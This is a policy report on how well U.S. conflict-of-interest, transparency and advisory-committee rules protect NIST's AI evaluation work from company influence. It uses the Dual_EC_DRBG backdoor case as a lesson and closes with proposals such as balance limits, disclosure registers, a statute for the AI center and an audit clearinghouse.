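Section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code is the strictest of these laws. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *18 U.S.C. § 208* (1994), it bars executive branch employees from participating "personally and substantially" in a particular government matter that will affect their own financial interests or those of certain people they have ties to outside the government. The ban also applies when the matter will affect the financial interests of an outside employer or any organization with which the employee is discussing a job. A willful violation is punishable by up to five years in prison.

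A NIST scientist who owns $100,000 of Microsoft shares can't test a Microsoft model unless she sells most of them or gets a waiver. If she starts negotiating for a job at Google, she can't take part in tests of Google's models either. But the statute doesn't apply if she only hopes that Google will hire her someday. It also doesn't cover very broad policies, so she could probably help write general advice for every organization that uses AI.

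The statute most likely doesn't bind guest researchers from companies. The U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* applies to officers and employees, including a "special Government employee". The definition reprinted in FLRA's *Conflict of Interest Statues* covers someone an agency retains, "with or without compensation", for temporary duties on no more than 130 days a year, so an unpaid adviser can count as an employee. But a guest researcher normally works under a research agreement, without a federal appointment, and a company engineer who spends two years at NIST full time would exceed the 130 days anyway.

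If section 208 applied to these engineers, their employer's financial interests would count as theirs. A firewall company's engineer couldn't work on a firewall guide without a waiver, even though that work is why the engineer is at NIST.

The statute does not cover contractors either. Their contracts and federal procurement rules can restrict conflicts of interest, but the contracting officer usually handles violations, rather than a prosecutor.

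Section 208 also doesn't cover dependence that involves no personal financial interest. For example, the AI center's staff might go easy on a developer because they need access to its next model, though none of them would gain any money.

### The conflict provision in the CRADA statute

When Congress created the CRADA, it told agencies to check that their standards of conduct for employees covered likely conflicts of interest, such as a present or former employee negotiating a CRADA or a patent license with the laboratory. If an agency can't resolve these conflicts under existing law, it must send Congress proposed changes to the law.

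The conflict-of-interest provision in the statute governing cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) is aimed at the NIST engineer who leaves to start a company and then asks former colleagues for a favorable agreement. It imposes no duty on the outside partner, so a vendor's engineer doesn't have to disclose a commercial interest in a design or leave the room while others discuss it. The statute also lets the head of an agency reserve 30 days to reject or change a CRADA before it takes effect, but most influence over a project would come after that period.

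### Advisory committee law

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 comes closest to addressing the overrepresentation of companies. *The Federal Advisory Committee System*, an early article on the act, explains that industrial interests had historically dominated committees on the environment. The act required balanced membership for the first time. Agencies must also announce committee meetings, normally hold them in public, and keep minutes. They must guard against inappropriate influence on the advice from special interests or from the official who appoints the members.

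NIST doesn't appear to run the AI consortium under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). In its July 2026 FAQs, NIST describes the work as research and doesn't mention advisory committee procedures. If the act applied, NIST would have to justify a steering committee made up mostly of developers, and outsiders could read the committee's minutes.

A consortium's status under the Federal Advisory Committee Act depends on whether an agency established or "utilized" it to get advice or recommendations, not on its name. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) note in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* that an advisory committee may be called a task force, panel or working group.

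NIST has a good argument that most of the consortium's work isn't advice to the agency. Members who build a testing tool are doing research, even if NIST learns from them. The closest official comparison is guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations, which says that an agency doesn't create an advisory committee by meeting contractors as a group to discuss carrying out a contract. A cooperative research and development agreement isn't a procurement contract, but the reasoning is similar.

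The argument is weaker for the task group on evaluation methods, because a ranked list of what to study looks a lot like a recommendation. The same concern applies to a steering committee that advises NIST's consortium manager.

Courts have read the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) narrowly. In a 1990 opinion by Judge Ginsburg, the court held that FACA didn't apply to a group of experts that advised the Food and Drug Administration under a contract with a private scientific federation. That ruling is of limited help to NIST because the federation had chosen and managed those experts, whereas NIST chooses the consortium's members and runs it. A challenge to one of the advisory groups would therefore have some chance of success, but a challenge to the whole consortium probably wouldn't.

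Even a successful challenge might not open the task groups to the public. In the preamble to its 2001 rule, reproduced in *FACA Final Rule*, the General Services Administration took the position that subcommittees reporting to a parent committee are not subject to the act. Many commenters on the proposed rule worried about this. Under that reading, NIST could hold an open meeting of the full consortium twice a year and leave the drafting to closed groups.

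FACA wouldn't keep companies off a committee either. ACUS's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* notes that some members serve as special government employees and others as representatives. A representative speaks for an outside interest and isn't bound by section 208. The act addresses a company's self-interest by including members with other interests.

### The Freedom of Information Act

Anyone can request NIST's records, including emails from companies, under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and NIST must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, a company generally no longer has to show that disclosure would harm its competitive position. It is enough that the company keeps the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy, which a CRADA can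 provide.

Suppose a developer emails NIST to say that a proposed test would cost $2 million and should be dropped. NIST might release the email with the figure blacked out. A reader could see that the developer had objected, but couldn't check whether the objection was honest. NIST can also withhold many of its internal discussions, which may contain its reason for agreeing to drop the test.

FOIA covers only records that exist and that the government holds. A request can't recover an unrecorded phone call or a company's internal messages about why it withheld data. Requests can also take months or years, so the act is more useful for finding out how a company influenced a guideline than for preventing that influence.

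### Scientific integrity and public comment

NIST's scientific integrity policy protects the conduct and reporting of research. If a manager ordered a scientist to change a measurement because a company disliked it, the scientist could complain under the policy. The policy binds NIST's staff and managers much more clearly than it binds partners, and it barely addresses a test that NIST never developed.

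The policy is also a weak defense against political direction. A May 2025 executive order put a senior political appointee at each agency in charge of handling alleged violations of the administration's scientific standards. A scientist's complaint that the White House had held back a report might therefore go to someone the president could remove.

Public comment lets outsiders object before NIST finishes a document. NIST's most detailed rules are for cryptography. It allows at least 90 days for comments on a new federal standard and at least 30 days for guidelines (NIST, 2016). It promises to post every comment and respond publicly, as far as the law allows, and to explain every substantive change to a draft.

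Those rules cover only cryptographic standards and guidelines. They might have prevented the dispute over NIST's delay in publishing comments on the NCCoE's guide to encrypted traffic, but they don't cover that guide because it showed how to use commercial products. They also don't apply to the AI consortium's drafts in general.

Comment periods are a good way to catch errors in a draft. They are less helpful when the draft omits a subject entirely, and NIST doesn't have to accept an objection even if it is correct.

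### Outside reviewers

The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT), which NIST calls its primary federal advisory committee, reviews the agency's policies, budget and programs. It is subject to FACA's rules on open meetings. It can recommend changes but can't order them. By law, most of its members come from American industry, and NIST's director appoints them. This makes it a better check on interference by another agency than on the influence of companies in general.

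The Commerce Department's inspector general can investigate misconduct and subpoena documents from companies, which a FOIA requester can't do. GAO works for Congress, so the Commerce Secretary can't tell it to stop. Both can see records that the public can't. But they normally investigate after the fact and need a reason to start. They also have fewer detailed rules to apply at NIST than at some other agencies, so a CRADA partner who gives self-serving advice may not have broken any.

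### The back door in Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST's worst known failure in cryptography shows how some of these safeguards work. In 2006 NIST published Special Publication 800-90, a guideline with four methods for generating random numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA) and very probably contained a back door.

Computers need unpredictable numbers to make encryption keys, because anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. A generator stretches a short secret seed into a long stream of bits that should look random.

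Dual_EC_DRBG uses two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. It is easy to multiply such a point by a whole number, but there is no known practical way to work backward from the result to the number. Leaving out some details, the generator and the back door work like this:

1. The generator holds a secret number *s*. It calculates *s*Q and outputs most of the bits of that point's x-coordinate.
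2. It calculates *s*P, and the x-coordinate of this point becomes the next secret number.
3. Whoever chose the constants could have picked a number *d* and set P = *d*Q. In the smallest version, the generator drops only 16 of 256 bits from its output, so this person can try all 65,536 possibilities and recover *s*Q.
4. Multiplying by *d* gives *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P. The person now has the next secret number and can predict everything that follows.

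Someone who knows P and Q but not *d* can't do this. The output also had a slight statistical bias, because the generator dropped too few bits. Dropping many more would have fixed the bias and made step 3 impractical. With half the bits gone, there would be 2¹²⁸ possibilities to try.

### What the warnings caught

Outsiders found both problems. The main account is NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), which includes separate reports by outside experts. Together with other sources, it gives this sequence:

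- **October 2004:** NIST staff asked where the constants had come from. The answer, from a company called Cygnacom, was that the NSA had said not to talk about it.
- **2005:** Members of a private standards group working on the same algorithm knew that the constants could hide a back door. A patent application from that January described the problem and a way to avoid it.
- **Early 2006:** Two independent studies showed that the output was biased. The cr.yp.to blog (2014), in comments sent to NIST, describes their results as clear and indisputable.
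- **2006:** NIST published the guideline with the algorithm in it.
- **August 2007:** Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson presented the possible back door at a cryptography conference.
- **November 2007:** The security writer Bruce Schneier raised it in *Wired*. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers, and no plans to withdraw the algorithm.
- **September 2013:** News reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA program to weaken encryption standards. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG.
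- **April 2014:** NIST removed it from the draft of a revised guideline.

Public review therefore found the flaws, but NIST didn't act on them properly for seven years. It added a method for users to generate their own constants, but the guideline recommended the NSA's, and products had to include those to pass NIST's validation program. Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who had worked on the guideline, reports in the 2015 presentation *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that nobody seems ever to have used the alternative.

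### Why NIST went ahead

NIST had no elliptic curve specialists on staff, so it relied on the NSA's expertise. Its own cryptographers concentrated on the methods they had contributed. NIST accepted the NSA's argument that the bias didn't need fixing.

The NSA also wanted existing devices to comply with the guideline, and the Defense Department was already using the algorithm. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer who took part in the review, found this argument very weak. Two computers don't need the same random-number generator to communicate, so NIST could have allowed other constants without breaking anything.

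Kelsey adds that the committee editing the private standard was insular and discounted outside criticism, and that one of its members championed the algorithm. The public couldn't easily follow the committee's work, yet NIST used much of that standard in its own guideline. NIST also kept poor records, which later made it hard to establish who had decided what.

NIST staff told the reviewers that they had asked, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" The answer depended on whether they trusted the NSA. They should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have a trapdoor, which they could have answered from the mathematics.

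### The 2014 review

NIST asked the VCAT to review its process, and the VCAT recruited seven experts. Three were academics, and the others came from Google, Microsoft, Visa and the American National Standards Institute. NIST hadn't carried out a formal internal investigation and looked to this panel for an independent view.

The transparency laws hindered the panel's work. Because of FACA, the panel's members couldn't write a joint report and had to submit individual findings to the VCAT. NIST could show unreleased documents to the VCAT's subcommittee, whose members were special government employees, but had to clear them through the FOIA process before giving them to the panel. The NSA was reviewing its own correspondence with NIST, and NIST couldn't speed up that review.

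The experts therefore judged the case without some of the most important evidence, and they didn't fully agree. Ronald Rivest of MIT thought the algorithm almost certainly contained an NSA back door. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs that either agency deliberately tried to weaken it. Preneel called NIST negligent but couldn't tell whether it was complicit, while Edward Felten of Princeton believed that NIST acted in good faith.

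Their advice overlapped much more. In its own conclusions, NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST:

- hire more technical experts and make more use of outside ones;
- document its decisions carefully and in the open;
- use open competitions to choose algorithms where appropriate;
- be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

Rivest suggested a team of about 40 cryptographers. Ellen Richey of Visa warned that businesses with an interest in proprietary technology could also have conflicts. She suggested recording their participation, disclosing what they had contributed, giving those contributions a second review, and possibly excluding the businesses from final decisions about them.

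### What NIST changed

In its reply, NIST (2015) reported that it had directed another $6 million to cryptography-related work and was reviewing its memorandum of understanding with the NSA. It also promised to publish comments on drafts, keep better records and create an appeals mechanism for people who thought it hadn't followed its process.

The final 2016 rules include several of these changes. NIST must explain where the constants in a new algorithm came from, name any agency that designed one, and acknowledge every contribution that significantly affects a document. If the rules had applied in 2006, the NSA's refusal to discuss the constants should have been enough to keep its version of Dual_EC_DRBG out.

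The final rules don't include the appeals mechanism. They say that NIST will "avoid or appropriately manage" conflicts of interest, without the specific steps Richey had suggested. NIST also committed to reviewing the rules every five years, but as of May 2026 the document history (2016) listed only the original version.

Kelsey thought the procedural changes might help but were "mostly not enough". He put more hope in a different culture at NIST, in-house experts, and a recognition that serious attackers target standards. Staff losses since January 2025 have made it harder for NIST to maintain that in-house expertise. The agency can still publish every comment it receives, but it needs experts to judge which ones are right.

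### What carries over to companies

The NSA differs from a company in that federal law requires NIST to consult it, and secrecy laws protect much of what it tells NIST. The NSA wanted to read other people's communications, whereas a company is more likely to want a test its product can pass. Companies also have competitors who can object.

NIST's reasons for trusting the NSA could also lead it to trust a company. An AI developer often knows more about its models than NIST does. It can argue that a new test would disrupt products already on the market, or send an engineer who stays on a task group for years and becomes the group's most useful member. Section 208 wouldn't have stopped the NSA's staff, since they had no personal financial stake in the algorithm.

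The case also offers one reason for optimism, because outsiders could study the published mathematics and find the flaws. They could do the same with a published AI test if NIST released enough of the method and data, but a test that depends on a developer's private model would be much harder to examine.

The table shows how far each safeguard covers a company's attempts to influence NIST. "Resources" means money, products and access to models. "Later" means the safeguard may reveal a problem but normally can't prevent it.

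| Safeguard | Agenda | Staff | Resources | Drafting | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 208 | Employees with a financial interest | Employees only | No | Employees with a financial interest | Employees with a financial interest |
| CRADA conflict provision | No | Present and former employees | No | No | No |
| FACA | Only for advisory groups | No | No | Only for advisory groups | Only for advisory groups |
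| FOIA | Later, if records exist | Later | Later, except confidential details | Later, in part | Later, in part |
| Scientific integrity policy | No | Mainly NIST's own staff | No | If someone distorts findings | If someone suppresses findings |
| Public comment | Only on plans NIST announces | No | No | Yes, if NIST acts on it | No |
| VCAT | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only | Later | Later |
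| Inspector general and GAO | Later | Later | Later | Later | Later |

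## Proposals for stronger safeguards

Private standards bodies face much the same problem as NIST, because many of the experts who write technical standards work for companies that sell the products covered. These bodies have rules about who takes part and how a group reaches a decision. The AI consortium meets only some of them, and NIST could adopt more. Other proposals would give NIST more public money, establish the AI center in law, or hand some testing to outside auditors. A few of these proposals would also give companies new ways to influence the work.

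### The rules for private standards bodies

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organization, accredits the bodies that write American National Standards. It requires these bodies to admit anyone with a direct and material interest in a standard, without undue financial barriers, and to stop any single interest from dominating the work (ANSI, 2025).

ANSI measures balance in the consensus body, the group that votes on a standard. Members fall into categories such as producers, users and people with a general interest. By ANSI's historical criteria, no category should make up more than a third of the group for a safety standard, or more than half for any other standard. ANSI can approve a different formula, and a group that doesn't meet the criteria has to seek members from underrepresented categories but doesn't have to expel existing ones.

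ANSI also gives an example of how to show consensus, in which a majority of the members vote and at least two-thirds of those voting approve, not counting abstentions. In a group of 30, at least 16 would have to vote, and if none of the 16 abstained, at least 11 would have to approve.

Federal policy has a similar definition. In Circular A-119, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies to prefer "voluntary consensus standards" to standards that the government writes for its own use. The bodies that write consensus standards must have a process that includes openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus. For balance, OMB sets no numerical limits and requires only that "no single interest" dominate the decisions.

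A 2004 law protects standards bodies with these qualities from the strictest kind of antitrust claim, in which a plaintiff doesn't need to prove harm to competition. Contreras (2019) describes a lawsuit by NSS Labs, a company that tested security products, against AMTSO, a group that set standards for such tests and whose main members included the vendor Symantec. AMTSO said the law protected it. The Justice Department intervened to argue that the court shouldn't dismiss the claims, because whether AMTSO qualified was still an open question of fact.

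The AI consortium compares with ANSI's rules as follows:

| | ANSI's rule | The AI consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Anyone directly and materially interested can take part | Organizations can apply, but individuals can't, and NIST doesn't publish its grounds for rejection |
| Balance | Limits on each category in the voting group | Outsiders can't check, because the committees' members aren't public |
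| Disclosure | Each voting member's name, affiliation and category, on request | A public list of organizations only |
| Objections | A written answer with reasons | No known requirement |
| Decisions | Documented consensus | NIST's manager has the final say |
| Appeals | A readily available procedure for complaints about the process | No known procedure |

The consortium might be more balanced than its membership figures suggest. Businesses and their associations and advisers have 112 of the 187 places, but many of them, such as banks and hospitals, mainly use AI. If NIST classed just 19 of the 112 as users, producers would no longer have a majority, and if it classed 50 that way, they would have only a third of the places. It matters more who sits on the steering committees and who does the drafting.

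The consortium may already have settled what a zero draft covers by the time a private standards body receives it. This weakens NIST's possible reply that the consortium does research and that the standards body will apply its own rules to the draft. OMB suggests in the circular that an agency could follow the same principles when it writes its own standard because no suitable private one exists. NIST could therefore use them for zero drafts without waiting for a new law.

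ANSI's rules have weaknesses too. Nobody has to test for dominance unless an interested party complains in writing, and a charity with one vote may still be unable to check a developer's cost estimate.

### Publishing who contributes what

NIST could extend the disclosure that Ellen Richey suggested in the 2014 review by publishing its signed agreements, the names of committee members, meeting minutes, and a register of contributions with estimated values. Outsiders could then see much more of how companies influence the agenda and the drafts, and where NIST depends on them for staff and other resources.

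The names of committee members would be the easiest to publish. ANSI's rules already make such names available on request, along with the sponsors of anyone who serves as an individual. In a reply to comments on its rules, ANSI said that even for technically qualified individuals, "someone is paying for their participation". For example, a retired engineer on a NIST committee might look independent if readers didn't know that an AI developer was paying for her time.

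NIST would need to publish only the common terms of the consortium's agreements and each member's list of contributions. The testing agreements with the five developers would be more revealing, especially any clause that lets a developer review or block a report on its own model. NIST could publish any such clause and still black out security details.

If each entry took two hours a year, a register covering 187 members would take 374 hours, or less than a fifth of one employee's time. The values would be rough. Unreleased models have no market price, so for them it would be more useful to list when the testers got access, for how long, and whether the developer had removed the safeguards.

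Publishing minutes is the most difficult proposal, because companies may become less candid. An engineer might tell a closed group that her company's model fails a test, but keep quiet if competitors and reporters could read her remarks. Companies could also raise objections in private phone calls instead of at meetings.

NIST could reduce this problem by publishing its decisions and reasons without recording who said what. For example, it could report that four developers asked to remove a retesting requirement, two universities objected, and NIST removed it because of the cost. Critics would then know what to challenge. Members would also have less need to speak to the press, something the 2026 terms restrict.

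### A limit on seats, and pay for civil society

Limiting the number of seats companies can hold would make it harder for them to dominate the drafting. If NIST applied ANSI's one-third limit to a steering committee of 12, AI producers could hold no more than four seats. The limit would make less sense for the whole consortium, because turning away producers above the limit would only deprive it of engineers who might have been useful.

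Companies would have reason to object, because they know the most about how their models work, and a committee with fewer of them might design a test that doesn't run properly. They could also send less experienced people, or leave on 30 days' notice. Sorting members into categories would cause arguments too, since a company like Microsoft both sells AI and uses it. ANSI deals with this by classifying members by the interest they represent in that particular work, and forbidding categories invented to get around the balance rule.

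Somebody also has to fill the seats that a limit leaves open. In Circular A-119, OMB tells agencies to consider whether fees and ways of working keep small firms and public interest groups out of a standards body. At the AI consortium, the main barrier is the cost of staff time. Paying each of the 32 civil society members $40,000 a year, enough for about one day a week of an engineer's time, would cost $1.28 million, or 2.3% of NIST's 2026 laboratory budget for AI.

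NIST couldn't pay nonprofits under a CRADA, so it would need a grant program. It would then be choosing which critics to support, and a group that relied on its grant might be reluctant to criticize the agency. An administration could also cut off groups it disliked. Paying the same amount to every nonprofit that met published conditions would leave less room for favoritism, though Congress or the Commerce Department could still end the program.

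### More money from Congress

With more public money, NIST would rely less on engineers and computing from companies. Congress rejected the administration's proposal to cut NIST's research and standards work by $150 million in fiscal 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. But it capped funding for the AI center, which tests advanced models. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the final agreement, which provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million through the center.

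The 2027 budget was still unsettled in early December 2026. The House had proposed cutting the laboratories' funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the Senate's bill on 12 November. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, from the committee's Republicans, puts the bill's funding for NIST as a whole at $1.1 billion. Temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

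H.R. 9363, a bill on the center by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. At a committee meeting in June, he called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. Even the higher figure would only have authorized spending, and Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately each year.

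More funding alone wouldn't solve the hiring problem, because most federal salaries are capped. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay limit for most government workers, and senior researchers at least five times as much. Obernolte's bill would let the center hire up to 15 experts at higher pay, capped at the vice president's salary.

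The Federation of American Scientists goes further, proposing that the Commerce Department sponsor a new research center for AI, like the one MITRE runs for the NCCoE. The center could pay closer to industry rates while staying independent of commercial interests. A small one might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. As an example of a large one, the federation cites an existing center with about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million. Recent centers have taken about 18 months to set up, which is a long time in AI. More money also would not give NIST a right to test unreleased models.

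### Putting the AI center into law

The AI center has no statute of its own, which made it easier for a Commerce Secretary to rename it and change its tasks by announcement. Obernolte's bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish the center in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, but it still had to pass the full House and the Senate.

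A bill that hasn't passed both chambers when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that Democrats will take over the majority that month, so any new version may look different. Committee approval also doesn't guarantee that a bill will become law. The same committee approved a bill for a similar center in 2024, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), and the center still has no statute.

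The bill would make the center harder to abolish, but the text in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) does little to make it independent:

- **Director.** The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal.
- **Publication.** The director "may" publish evaluations, so the White House could still ask for a pause like the one in June 2026.
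- **Secrecy.** Information from a developer would be exempt from FOIA, and the center could publish it only with the developer's consent.
- **Regulation.** No federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate a related activity of the developer.
- **Conflicts of interest.** The bill has no new rules for staff or partners.
- **Duration.** The section creating the center would expire after five years.

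The secrecy clauses are useful because a developer is more likely to admit that its model can help with a cyberattack if a regulator can't use the admission against it. But the bill doesn't make clear whether a test score counts as the developer's information when government staff ran the test. If it does, a company could block publication of a bad result. A company might even argue that giving a document to the center bars a state regulator from using it, although that argument would be weak if the regulator had obtained the document separately.

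Some parts of the bill would help. The center would have to report to Congress every year on its budget, priorities and consultations with other agencies. The director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council, without first persuading the Commerce Secretary. But the annual report would also have to cover ways to recruit staff, including temporary assignments from organizations outside government, and those assignments could bring in more people with divided loyalties.

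Congress may not be able to protect the director much better than this. In its proposal for a clearinghouse, the Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have limited the independence of federal agencies. Congress could more easily require the center to publish its evaluations by default and give written reasons for any exception. Some findings may be dangerous to publish, but the center could send those to the relevant committees of Congress instead.

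Obernolte is also working on a much broader bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), which they released in June as a discussion draft, includes a section on the center. It would also let federal law override state AI laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

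Combining the two could make the center more attractive to capture. If states couldn't enforce many of their own AI laws, the center's voluntary tests would become a larger part of what restrained developers, and a lenient test would be worth more to them. A bill that dealt only with the center would avoid this.

Congress can also protect NIST's agenda by writing specific tasks into law. In June the same House committee approved one bill for a NIST pilot program on documenting AI models and another for a voluntary program to report flaws in AI systems, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. A later Commerce Secretary couldn't lawfully cancel a program that Congress had required just because companies or the White House disliked it.

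But Congress can also leave a subject out. One of the June bills would have NIST improve how people measure data centers' use of energy and water. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, also wanted NIST to study data centers' effects on surrounding communities. She didn't offer her amendment because, she said, the majority had threatened to withdraw the bill if she did. The chairman, Brian Babin, replied that he encouraged debate but that members shouldn't assume the committee would consider every idea. Roll Call doesn't report that any company had asked for the omission.

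### An independent clearinghouse for audits

When a developer pays for an outside evaluation of its model, it normally chooses the evaluator. An auditor that writes a harsh report may not get another contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes to remove that choice. A federal clearinghouse would set minimum standards for auditors, accredit those that met them, and assign an auditor to each developer. Companies that opted in would fund the system through fees.

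Suppose five developers each paid $2 million a year into a common fund, and the clearinghouse assigned their auditors. A developer whose auditor found a serious flaw couldn't switch to a friendlier firm the following year. Public companies already have to use auditors that answer to an independent board, but they can still choose which firm to hire.

The main difficulty is that the scheme would be voluntary. A developer that disliked its auditor could leave, taking a fifth of the money in this example with it. The clearinghouse might then hesitate to accredit the strictest auditors. Congress could make membership compulsory, or government buyers could insist on an audit from the clearinghouse, but either step would bring the scheme closer to regulation and raise costs for small developers.

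The clearinghouse would also need test methods, and might well take them from NIST. Companies that had influenced a NIST test would then influence every audit that used it, even if the clearinghouse assigned auditors fairly. The proposal only addresses who does the testing, so it would work best if NIST also disclosed more about how it develops its methods.

### A foundation that could accept private gifts

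Another proposal is for Congress to authorize a nonprofit NIST Foundation, similar to the one that supports the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Federation of American Scientists describes it as a way to raise money from companies and philanthropists, bring outside groups together and run fellowships. The federation thinks the foundation could strengthen NIST's ties with outsiders but couldn't supply the lasting, large-scale expertise that the Commerce Department needs for AI.

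A foundation could help NIST, which has lost hundreds of staff, by paying for visiting scientists while Congress is still debating the budget. It could also make NIST less dependent on any one company if it raised money from many donors and let NIST choose the projects.

NIST could start designing projects to suit the donors. In the NIH alcohol trial, officials courted the companies even though their money was also to come through a foundation. Philanthropic donors can have strong views too, as the dispute over the planned award to RAND showed.

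The size of a gift matters less than what it pays for. A $5 million donation would be about 0.6% of the 2026 budget for NIST's laboratories, but half of what the AI center receives in a year. If it came from an AI developer and paid for the center's evaluations, the staff would know that a harsh report could cost them the next donation.

Congress could make the foundation publish every gift, limit how much any one donor gives, and ban gifts for work that tests a donor's own products. Donors might then give less, especially if they had hoped to choose the research. Under those rules, a foundation could usefully fund fellowships in fields where its donors have nothing to sell. It would still be a poor way to fund the AI center's evaluations, because the companies with the most money to give are the ones whose models the center tests.
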